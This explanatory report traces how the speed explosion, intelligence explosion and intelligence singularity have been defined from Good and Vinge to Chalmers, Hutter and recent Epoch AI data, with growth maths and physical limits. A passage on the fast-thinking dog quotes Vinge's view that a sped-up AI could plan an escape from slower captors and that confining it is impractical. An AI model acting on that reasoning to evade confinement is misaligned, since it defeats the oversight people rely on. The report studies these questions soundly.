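# How the speed explosion, the intelligence explosion and the intelligence singularity differ

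## What do the three terms mean, and who defined them?

A speed explosion, an intelligence explosion and an intelligence singularity are three things that might happen once machines design better machines. In a speed explosion, computing resources (the amount of calculation available per unit of time) increase rapidly. The classic argument is that this happens because faster computers design still faster ones. In an intelligence explosion, intelligence rapidly rises far above the human level. In an intelligence singularity, intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

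People often call any of these "the singularity". They differ in what is growing, and in whether it only grows fast or reaches infinity by some date.

| What grows | It grows rapidly | It becomes infinite in finite time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing resources | speed explosion | speed singularity |
| Intelligence | intelligence explosion | intelligence singularity |

The speed singularity comes up mostly because the best-known argument for a speed explosion leads there if one takes its arithmetic literally.

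### From Good to Yudkowsky

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in a 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that human intelligence would fall far behind. Good favoured building such a machine early and tied human survival to doing so, according to the extracts on organism.earth. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good had already imagined people asking a machine to design a better one, with an explosive development in science to follow.

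Good left out a step in his argument that the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later supplied in *The Singularity*. If people design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine can design one better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on. The argument doesn't require computers to get faster or intelligence to become infinite. Good also didn't say how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, a 2011 essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), makes the fair point that Good's idea was more about how the explosion begins than how far or how fast it goes.

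Twenty years after Good, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff modelled growth in the size of a research community rather than in the intelligence of machines. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) imagined machines of roughly human ability joining the community of computer scientists. Their research makes computing cheaper, so people can buy more of these machines. In Solomonoff's equations, the size of the community becomes infinite at a finite date. An infinity in science usually means that the equations are ceasing to hold. Solomonoff did not believe in this one and instead predicted growth by a factor of at least 100. The equations don't require any of the researchers to be cleverer than a person.

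In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, took up the word "singularity" in a 1983 opinion piece and spread it with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). The essay applied the term to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, whether in computers, in networks, in people closely joined to machines or through biology. Vinge chose the word because prediction fails at that point, when people have to throw out their old models of the world and "a new reality rules". He described the change as an exponential runaway, which does not involve infinity because exponential growth is finite at every date.

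Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of runaway machine intelligence but missed its most disturbing consequences. Good had called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge did not expect it to be docile, and thought it would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits.

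In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became prominent for warning about the dangers of AI, gave the speed argument its best-known form in an online essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. He argued that computing speed doubles every two years of research. Once AI systems do the research, each doubling also doubles the speed of research, so the next one takes half as long and the total time approaches a limit. Yudkowsky put the same argument to a mailing list that November, but introduced it with Good's idea that smarter beings can invent still smarter ones. The economist Robin Hanson noticed the switch between speed and intelligence, and began his reply with "Computer power does not equal smartness" (Hanson, 1996).

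Yudkowsky (1998) more or less agreed, saying in a later post that the argument illustrated positive feedback but did not describe a plausible situation. He listed increases in intelligence, as opposed to mere speed, among its omissions.

### Chalmers's three senses of "singularity"

Chalmers drew the distinction in a philosophy journal twelve years later. Chalmers kept Good's term "intelligence explosion", called the Solomonoff and Yudkowsky argument the "speed explosion", and held that either explosion could in principle happen without the other. For the purposes of the argument, Chalmers also assumed that making a machine faster without changing anything else does not make it more intelligent.

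Chalmers found people using "singularity" in a loose, a moderate and a very strict sense. The loose sense is ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. The moderate sense is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, in which each generation of machines builds a more intelligent one. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence both go to infinity. In Chalmers's example of how this could happen, a machine takes two years of subjective time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and every successor does the same. The first round takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. Infinitely many generations then fit into four years, and speed and intelligence pass every finite level.

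Chalmers adopted the moderate sense as the core one and said explicitly that an intelligence explosion counts as a singularity whether or not it involves a speed explosion or any infinity. So when he argues that there will be a singularity, he concludes that AI far more intelligent than humans will exist, which doesn't require anything to become infinite.

### Hutter's definitions

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter agreed with nearly all of this and wanted to know something that Chalmers had stepped around, namely what it would mean for intelligence to explode. That took a finer vocabulary. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, set out a list of terms, of which these matter most here:

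| Term | Hutter's definition | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity | "infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time" | The quantity need not be intelligence |
| Intelligence explosion | "rapidly increasing intelligence far beyond human level" | No infinity, and no particular cause |
| Intelligence singularity | "infinite intelligence in finite time" | A singularity in which the quantity is intelligence |
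| Speed explosion/singularity | "rapid/infinite increase of computational resources" | "Rapid" for the explosion, "infinite" for the singularity |

Hutter shortens "computational resources" to "comp".

Hutter and Chalmers agree on much, but they use some of the same words for different things. Chalmers uses "singularity" for what Hutter calls an intelligence explosion. A reader who applies Hutter's definition of "singularity" to Chalmers's article will wrongly think that Chalmers predicted infinite intelligence. They also define "superintelligence" differently. Chalmers reserves it for AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Hutter uses "super-intelligence" for anything above the human level and "hyper-intelligent" for machines incomprehensibly far above that level.

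"Speed" is the most misleading of the shared words. Chalmers's speed explosion concerns the processing speed of computers. A footnote distinguishes it from a "population explosion", a rapidly growing number of AI researchers, which Chalmers also finds in Solomonoff. Hutter's comp includes both. Hutter describes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, and an outward one, in which more and more matter becomes computers of fixed efficiency. In 2012 Hutter saw both under way, with "more and faster computers". A company that doubles its stock of identical chips therefore adds to a speed explosion in Hutter's sense, even though no single program runs any faster on them.

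Hutter is not perfectly consistent either. The article's first paragraph describes the technological singularity as infinite progress in finite time and calls the intelligence explosion one popular scenario for it, although Hutter's own definition of an intelligence explosion involves no infinity. Hutter also says that physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but accepts a planet converted into the best possible computers as a reasonable approximation to one. The definitions are still more useful than the older ones because they distinguish the quantity that grows from the way it grows.

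### How usage has changed since

Much recent writing defines an intelligence explosion by its pace. In September 2026, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* by Alan Chan and many co-authors, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They define the term as years of AI progress happening in months or less, which they think automating AI research could cause. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use the term more broadly, for decades of scientific, technological and intellectual development happening in years or months.

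Whether events count as an intelligence explosion can depend on whether the definition is based on pace or level. Suppose AI progress ran at ten times its usual rate for six months and then stalled, leaving systems slightly better than the best human researchers. This would be an intelligence explosion as Chan and co-authors define it, because five years of progress would have happened in half a year. It would not meet Hutter's definition, because intelligence would not have gone far beyond the human level.

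*Three types of intelligence explosion*, another paper from 2025, uses a definition closer to Hutter's, in which AI capabilities rise rapidly to well past human performance. Its authors set no threshold for how rapid the rise must be, and concede that any threshold would be fairly arbitrary. Hutter's "rapidly" is just as vague, so two people who accept his definition could still disagree about whether a rise over twenty years qualifies.

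In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) objects to the word "intelligence". Ord writes that several recent models follow how efficiently AI systems use computing, and hence how much AI labour is available, but leave out how intelligent those systems are. Ord would call the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". It may well be a lower bound on what would happen, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, but Ord thinks somebody still has to model the intelligence explosion itself.

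The meaning of "singularity" has also changed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-authored, notes in a footnote that people now commonly use the word for the outcome of any rapid AI take-off, including growth that has no mathematical singularity. This usage is close to Vinge's original one.

The rest of this report uses Hutter's definitions, except for "superintelligence". A singularity always involves a quantity that becomes infinite in finite time, a speed explosion can come from more machines as well as faster ones, and an intelligence explosion may stop at a finite level. "Superintelligence" here means AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all intellectual tasks, which is closer to Chalmers's use.

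### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

An explosion and a singularity differ in the shape of their growth curves. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the quantity doubles at regular intervals. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity grows.

Ord uses one equation for linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth: dA/dt = kA^r. A is the quantity, dA/dt is the rate at which it increases, and k is a positive constant. The exponent r sets how strongly the current size of A feeds back into its growth. When r = 0, there is no feedback and growth is linear. Growth is exponential when r = 1 and hyperbolic when r is above 1. The curves below all start at 1 and initially grow at the same rate (k = 1), and the hyperbolic one has r = 2.

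| Time t | Linear: 1 + t | Exponential: e^t | Hyperbolic: 1/(1 - t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1.999 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 10 | 11 | 22,026 | no meaningful value |

For the first few tenths of a unit of time, the exponential and hyperbolic curves are so close that they would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. The hyperbolic curve then grows much faster. Its first doubling takes 0.5 units, the next 0.25 and the next 0.125. Its infinitely many doublings take exactly 1 unit in total, so it passes every finite level before t = 1. The exponential curve also passes every finite level eventually, reaching a million at about t = 13.8 and a billion at about t = 20.7, but it never becomes infinite at any particular time.

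Exponential growth can therefore produce an explosion if it is fast enough, but it can never produce a singularity. For example, Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing resources multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on them, has been growing about tenfold a year. Another decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, but even a thousand years of such growth would not reach a singularity.

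A curve that goes to infinity may also describe a quantity that stays finite in reality. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Animal populations often grow exponentially at first and then level off in an S-shape as they run short of room, and hyperbolic growth could reach a limit in the same way. The formula might still fit well for a while before that happens. Even a short period could matter, because in the table the climb from 10 to 1,000 takes less than a tenth of a unit of time.

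## How would a speed explosion work, and what would stop it?

In the classic argument for a speed explosion, AI systems take over from the human engineers who have so far doubled computing speed about every two years. The AI systems have the same abilities as the engineers and run on the best computers available, so each doubling halves the time they need for the next one. The doublings take two years, then one year, then six months.

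The nth doubling takes 2/2^(n-1) years, and the first n doublings together take 4(1 - 1/2^n) years. Ten doublings make computers 1,024 times as fast and take 3.996 years. The total stays below four years however many more follow, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, which would be a speed singularity. Hutter considers this the most compelling argument for a singularity. He also points out that, oddly, if the argument is valid, Moore's law, the trend it starts from, predicts its own breakdown through a huge acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

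The AI engineers experience no acceleration, because each doubling takes two years of their subjective time. Their speed grows exponentially in subjective time but hyperbolically in calendar time, because each doubling shortens the calendar time that a subjective year takes. If the improvements arrived continuously rather than at the end of each doubling, speed A would follow the equation dA/dt = kA^r with r = 2 and become infinite after about 2.9 calendar years.

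The argument assumes that thinking is the only slow step in making a better computer, that each doubling takes the same amount of thought, and that there is no minimum physical size, energy or duration at which the doublings have to stop. In his 1996 reply to Yudkowsky, Hanson asked for a more detailed case for the doublings, and by 1998 Yudkowsky agreed that nothing justified assuming they would continue for ever.

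### Chips also have to be built

Suppose a two-year generation consists of one year of design and one year of fabrication, and faster computers speed up only the design.

| Doubling | Years it takes if everything speeds up | Total years | Years it takes if only design speeds up | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3rd | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 4.75 |
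| 4th | 0.25 | 3.75 | 1.125 | 5.9 |
| 5th | 0.125 | 3.9 | 1.06 | 6.9 |
| 10th | 0.004 | 3.996 | 1.002 | 12.0 |

Five doublings now take 6.9 years instead of 3.9, and growth settles at one doubling a year. Even infinitely fast designers could only double the original rate of progress, because they can't speed up fabrication, which takes half of the original two years. If fabrication took a tenth of that time instead of half, they could make progress ten times as fast as the original rate, with a doubling every 2.4 months, but there would still be no singularity.

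A speed explosion could still happen. Over twenty years, computers would become about 1,000 times as fast if their speed doubled every two years, and about 260,000 times as fast on the schedule with a year of fabrication per doubling.

The fabrication year need not stay fixed either, since Hutter expects the AI systems to supply blueprints for better factory machines as well as better computers. If each generation cut fabrication time by 10%, total fabrication time would be ten years, and the singularity would again be possible, twelve years after the start. Any minimum duration, even a second, would rule it out again (a later section gives the general condition). Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time for a generation can get arbitrarily close to zero. The original series requires short generations quite early. Its fifth doubling takes six and a half weeks and its eleventh takes 17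 hours, whereas a silicon wafer spends about three months going through an advanced factory.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky considered how much chip design depends on the speed of the engineers' computers. He imagined giving Intel's engineers only computers from 1998, or else computers from 2018, sealed so that the engineers couldn't learn how they worked. He did not expect the old computers to return progress to its 1998 level, or the new ones to make it ten times faster, but he conceded that he didn't work at Intel and couldn't really know.

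The long-run record fits this guess. Genewein and colleagues report that the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, which is a total factor of tens of billions. Chip designers used the better computers throughout, yet the rate of improvement stayed about the same. Better computers may have helped a good deal while chips became harder to improve, so that the two effects roughly cancelled out. The thought experiment and the record suggest that the feedback loop is weak as long as people do the thinking. They don't refute the argument about AI engineers, because the human engineers' own thinking didn't get any faster.

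### If each doubling takes more thought

Ord observes that sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more labour, partly because the easier ideas are found first and partly because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. This contradicts the second assumption, but the conclusion may still hold.

Suppose that each doubling takes c times as much thought as the one before. The engineers also think twice as fast, so the calendar time for each doubling changes by a factor of c/2, and speed becomes infinite in a finite time only if c is less than 2. If c = 1.5, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, and speed becomes infinite after eight years rather than four. If c = 2, every doubling takes two years and growth is only exponential. If c is above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last.

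Historically, the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen far more slowly than that. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that doubling the density of chips every two years took 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. This is an increase of roughly 14% per doubling, over about 21 doublings. With c = 1.14, the series reaches infinity after 4.7 years, so difficulty rising at its historical rate would delay the singularity by only eight months. The difficulty could rise much more steeply as a technology nears its limits. Ord adds that Moore's law has also needed more and more capital, which thinking faster does not by itself supply.

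A speed explosion doesn't require speed to double with each generation. Ord credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with an improved version of the argument, published in 1999 and 2003, in which each generation of machines can bring a smaller percentage gain than the last. Suppose the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, so that speeds are 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on. If the first generation takes two years, the next three take 2/4, 2/9 and 2/16 of a year, and infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years. This is less than the four years needed with doubling because the squares grow faster at first, and the powers of two overtake them only at the seventh generation.

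If the nth generation is only n times as fast as the first, there is no singularity. The generations take 2, 1, 2/3 and 1/2 years, and this sum grows without limit, though very slowly:

| Speed of the nth generation | Years for 10 generations | Years for 1,000 | Years for 1,000,000 | Years for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| n | 5.9 | 15 | 29 | infinite |

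The millionth generation is a million times as fast as the first and arrives after 29 years. Speed that rises by a fixed amount per generation therefore grows roughly exponentially over time, doubling about every 1.4 years. Moravec found that the borderline for a singularity is only slightly above n, at n log(n) log(log(n)) and so on. If the nth generation's speed is n^1.1, a singularity occurs after about 21 years.

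Moravec's version makes the second assumption much easier to satisfy, but not the first. If each generation takes a year to manufacture, a million generations take at least a million years.

### Better computers and more computers

In Hutter's inward explosion, computers get better until they reach what he calls computronium, the best computer theoretically possible per unit of matter. In the outward explosion, computers multiply until no accessible matter is left. Hutter considers the outward explosion the dangerous one for people, who would soon be competing with the machines for resources.

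Only better computers fit the four-year series neatly, because they can let each AI engineer think faster. More computers of the same kind add engineers who think at the old speed, and twice as many engineers usually do less than twice the work. Doubling computing power this way therefore shortens the next round by less than half.

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes two hardware feedback loops that correspond to Hutter's two explosions. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, and AI running on those chips designs better ones still. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, which make more chips to run more AI. The paper also describes a software loop, which has the shortest delay because it needs no new hardware. The chip technology loop is slower because a factory has to make the new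 chips before AI can run on them. The chip production loop has the longest delay because somebody has to build the factory first. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill therefore expect explosions that rely on hardware to start more gradually, although they think these could become very fast later.

The production loop currently depends on a handful of companies. *What you need to know about AI chips*, a 2026 overview from Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI, explains that the supply chain can expand only as fast as its slowest part. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. Three companies make most of the high-speed memory that the chips need, and memory supply was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest features. If AI made TSMC's factories twice as productive overnight,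 AI chip output would not double until the memory makers caught up.

The chip technology loop can also lose a source of growth. AI programs work well with less precise numbers, and halving the bits per number roughly doubles how much computing a chip can do. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Going from 32 to 4 gave about three doublings, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

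Both kinds of growth have mattered about equally in recent years. According to figures from Epoch AI, spending on AI chips rose from about $22 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, adjusted for inflation. Average performance per dollar rose about two and a half times over the same period. Together, these increases raised the computing power sold per quarter six- to sevenfold. Spending only roughly tracks the number of chips, because newer chips cost more than older ones.

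### The physical limits

Hutter cites Hans Bremermann and Seth Lloyd on the ultimate limits of computing. In the 1960s, Bremermann calculated that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10^50 bits per second. He took the kilogram's energy from E = mc², about 9 × 10^16 joules, and divided it by Planck's constant. In 2000, Lloyd used a stricter account of how quickly a physical system can change from one distinguishable state to another, and found a similar limit of about 5 × 10^50 operations per second for a kilogram.

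Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second, so a kilogram of chips is about 35 orders of magnitude below these limits. The limits matter little in practice, because Lloyd's ideal computer turns its whole mass into energy for the calculation and runs at hundreds of millions of degrees.

Energy becomes a constraint much earlier. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature. An H100 uses 700 watts, or about 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation, which is about 200 million times Landauer's minimum. The room for improvement is smaller than that, because each operation erases many bits. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use less energy than the minimum, but nobody has made them competitive.

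The supply of energy is limited too. AI data centres draw tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's overview. Taking 30 gigawatts as the starting point gives these rough upper bounds:

| Source of growth | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|
| Chips as efficient as Landauer's minimum allows | 2 × 10^8 |
| Using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 6 × 10^6 |
| Using the Sun's entire output instead | a further 2 × 10^9 |

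The first two factors multiply to about 10^15, or fifty doublings. This is a generous upper limit for ordinary computers on Earth, and it leaves room for an enormous speed explosion. At one doubling every nine months, computing would take 37 years to reach it.

In the original series, all fifty doublings would take just under four years, but the last would have to take about a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels about 34 metres in that time, so a signal could not cross a chip factory, let alone direct any manufacturing there. The series therefore becomes physically impossible well before computers run out of energy.

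Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that effective compute could increase by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Their figure includes gains from better algorithms, so it isn't directly comparable with the table, but it also implies a distant ceiling.

Expanding beyond the Earth would raise the limit on growth but would not restore the singularity. Hutter notes that the speed of light is the only theoretical limit on how fast an outward explosion can expand. The volume of a sphere expanding at the speed of light grows with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential growth. So once computers cannot improve any further, an outward explosion must slow to less than exponential growth, even if nothing else limits it.

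### How fast computing is growing now

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from a factor of roughly six in 2023. The doubling time rose from under five months to about nine. Growth shows some signs of slowing further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

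The number of AI systems that people can run has grown faster. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, counting all the chips sold to date. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Raw computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6 times over the same year. The larger number comes from an index that also counts memory and communication between chips, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* page describes. An agent often has to wait for data, so a chip with faster memory can run more agents without doing more arithmetic per second.

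Growth of 2.5 times a year is, by most standards, fast enough for a speed explosion in Hutter's sense. In the classic argument, growth also speeds itself up, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Between 2023 and 2024, however, the doubling time of chip sales got longer.

A falling growth rate is easy to miss because the absolute increases can keep getting larger. If sales grow sixfold and then 2.5-fold, they go from 1 unit to 6 to 15. The second increase is 9 units and the first is 5, although the growth rate has more than halved. Li's figure doesn't show acceleration either, because it covers a single year and acceleration is a change in the growth rate between periods.

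A weak feedback loop could exist despite the slowdown if another driver of growth is weakening. Faster growth would not prove that a loop exists, either. Epoch AI attributes the growth of 2023 to a surge in demand for AI computing after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with Nvidia's new H100 leading the growth. The growth rate jumped because companies bought far more chips to meet that demand, without AI taking over chip design.

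Much of the growth still comes from rising spending, which has its own limits. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is nearly $1 trillion a year and thinks that speeding up the production of computing power would require dramatic economic changes. According to a June 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Spending on chips grew by roughly 75% a year between early 2024 and late 2025. At that rate, $1 trillion of annual spending would reach about $16 trillion in five years, more than a tenth of the world's current economic output. Outward growth can continue at this rate only if AI makes the economy much larger or takes a much larger share of it.

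Chip performance per dollar is a better measure for detecting the loop in the classic argument, because it removes most of the effect of bigger budgets. Epoch AI finds that it improved by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The average rate over the whole period is almost the same as the roughly 50% a year that Genewein and colleagues report for the past six decades.

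## Does a faster mind become a more intelligent one?

Extra computing power can make an AI system more intelligent or only quicker, depending on what it speeds up. Hutter considers what happens when it speeds up an agent (anything that observes and acts) or its environment (everything the agent deals with). Much of an AI system's environment is software, such as databases, simulations and other AI systems, so faster computers can speed up the environment as well as the agent.

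| What runs faster | Thinking time per observation | Information per decision | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and environment equally | same | same | the same decisions, sooner |
| Only the agent | more | less, for the same amount of thought | better reasoned, until the information runs out |
| Only the environment | less | more | better informed, until the agent can't take in any more |

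When an agent and its environment both run ten times as fast, the agent sees the same things, thinks the same thoughts between observations and acts in the same way. The speedup makes no difference except relative to an outside clock.

An agent that speeds up alone has more time to reflect on each observation, which Hutter considers a key aspect of intelligence. Hutter expects better decisions but suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. A doctor who could think for a month between two blood tests would probably make a better diagnosis than one who had a minute, but a century of thought might not improve it further.

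Speeding up only the environment is equivalent to slowing down the agent, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent less intelligent. In Hutter's example, if your slow colleagues answered every question immediately, you would know more each time you made a decision. This benefit is limited too, because an agent with limited computing power can only read and search through so much information.

The answer also depends on which clock one uses. A chess program that runs ten times as fast plays better in a tournament with ordinary clocks, because it can consider ten times as many positions per move. If the tournament clocks also run ten times as fast, it plays exactly as before.

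### Insiders and outsiders

Hutter extends the case of equal speed-up to a whole society, in a simulated world whose inhabitants are software, perhaps copies of human minds. If all the extra computing went into running this world faster, the inhabitants, whom Hutter calls insiders, would notice nothing, because their thoughts, clocks and conversations would speed up by the same factor.

They could find out only by looking at the physical world, where people would seem to slow down but not become less intelligent. If computing grew hyperbolically, the insiders could live through an endless future before a fixed date on the outside calendar, and the outside world would eventually seem to them to stop.

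Hutter's outsiders are ordinary humans whose thinking does not speed up. They might follow events for a while by recording them and replaying them in slow motion. At a thousandfold speed-up, one day of recordings would take almost three years to watch. Eventually their recorders would also be too slow, and they would have only coarse statistics.

Hutter adds that an efficient society would compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Outsiders might see intelligence rise up to a point, but after that they couldn't tell a further rise from any other incomprehensible activity. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable to both insiders and outsiders.

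Chalmers was more optimistic about this in a reply to commentators. An accelerated world would probably contain some processes that had not sped up, which the insiders could compare themselves with. Chip manufacturing is a good candidate. At a thousandfold speed-up, the three months a silicon wafer spends in the factory would feel like 250 years. Chalmers also expects changes to the insiders' algorithms to make a qualitative difference they would notice.

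A uniform speed-up could have enormous effects even if nobody became more intelligent. Insiders running a thousand times as fast as outsiders could do a thousand years of mathematics in one calendar year. If they sent out their theorems, the outsiders would receive centuries of progress at once.

### More agents instead of faster ones

The extra computing could instead go into adding inhabitants. Hutter argues that each inhabitant would then have a fixed amount of computing, so individual intelligence would stay bounded even if the algorithms improved. The society might still produce more inventions per year because more individuals would be working on them.

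Hutter allows that the society, regarded as a single organism, might undergo an intelligence explosion. Ant colonies and beehives seem more intelligent than single ants and bees. But it isn't obvious that a colony keeps getting more intelligent as it grows without limit, and Hutter sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

### The fast-thinking dog

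The classic objection to equating speed with intelligence comes from Vinge, who distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that merely runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would be more than a faster human mind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life.

Vinge thought weak superhumanity could still be dangerous. Suppose your captors think a million times more slowly than you do, so that every half minute of their time gives you about a year to plan your escape. Vinge had little doubt that you would find a way out, and concluded that confining such an AI would be impractical.

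In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) used the dog to argue against the idea of a singularity. He argued that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess, and that human intelligence depends on much besides speed, including years of experience and training. He also quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust" that solves every problem. Walsh expected AI to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, but he did not expect runaway growth.

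Yampolskiy (2017) offers several replies to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near*. One is that IQ tests are timed, so a faster mind would score higher. This is true, but the higher score would reflect the time limit more than intelligence. Another is that a dog might learn to play decent chess if somebody could train it for thousands of years. Yampolskiy also dismisses Walsh's argument as speculation until someone can experiment on an accurately simulated dog. But the chess-playing dog is speculation too, and even if it did learn, the training would explain much of its success.

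Yampolskiy's comparison with an old computer chip is more convincing. Intel's 286 processor was too slow to recognise live speech, but a faster version could do it. When a task has a deadline, more speed can allow a system to succeed where it would otherwise fail.

A simpler reply to Walsh's argument is that the mind to be sped up would be a human's, not a dog's, so it would start with everything that humans can already do. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that the possibility of emulating a human brain on a computer weakens the argument. Chalmers asks us to consider a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved in five years with hundreds of geniuses. This would take hundreds of minds running about 160 million times as fast as ours. Chalmers thinks such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, even if none of its algorithms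 were better than a human's.

The best reply is that many AI programs use anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point with an answer and usually give a better one if they run for longer. A chess program that looks further ahead chooses better moves, so at a fixed number of minutes per move, a faster computer makes it a better player. Hutter points out that some of these algorithms eventually find the best possible answer to simple, well-defined problems, usually in search and planning. On more realistic problems, which usually involve learning, they tend to level off below the best answer. The dog is an extreme case of this levelling off, because no amount of extra time would start it searching through chess moves.

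Walsh's own account of deep learning suggests another weakness in the analogy. Walsh wrote that speech and image recognition had improved largely because researchers trained bigger neural networks on more data, which took more processing power. The extra power made possible a different program, which could do things that the old one couldn't do at any speed. Walsh would respond that people had to improve the learning algorithms, because networks that were better at recognising speech did nothing to improve deep learning.

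### Speed, numbers and quality

In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could far surpass ours. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes them as follows. A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, and needn't be any faster.

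Each way of spending computing leads most directly to one of these:

| What the computing pays for | What it yields directly | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Running the same AI system faster | speed | the system may have nothing useful to do with the time |
| Running more copies | collective | the task has to divide into parts, and somebody has to combine the results |
| Training a larger system | quality | the gain depends on the training method and data |

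Speeding up one mind has different effects from adding more minds. The reading group's summary gives the example of looking up a fact online. Someone working at ten times the speed would find it ten times as fast, whereas ten people searching separately would be only a little faster than one. A single fast mind also doesn't have to spend time communicating with others, and it can work quickly through steps that have to happen in order. So it can generally do whatever a comparable group can, although a group may benefit from its members' different knowledge and approaches.

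Bostrom thinks the three forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks but could each eventually produce the others. For example, a speed superintelligence could use its extra time to design a quality superintelligence. A speed explosion could therefore lead to an intelligence explosion even if speed alone did not make any mind more intelligent.

### What current AI systems gain from thinking longer

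Researchers can run something close to the dog experiment on today's language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. They can leave a trained model unchanged and let it use more computing on each question. They usually measure this computing in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word.

Accuracy generally rises at first with longer reasoning, but each further gain takes more tokens. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that accuracy in competitive programming rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reasoning length, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 50,000 to 100,000 tokens helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, but takes five times as many extra tokens.

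Training a model to think for longer also takes a lot of computation. Ordinary attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others, requires computation that rises with the square of the number of tokens. At an average of about 100,000 tokens per answer, a single training step took around four hours on 256 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The researchers worked around this by dividing the thinking among parallel threads, each of which checked and revised its own work over several rounds.

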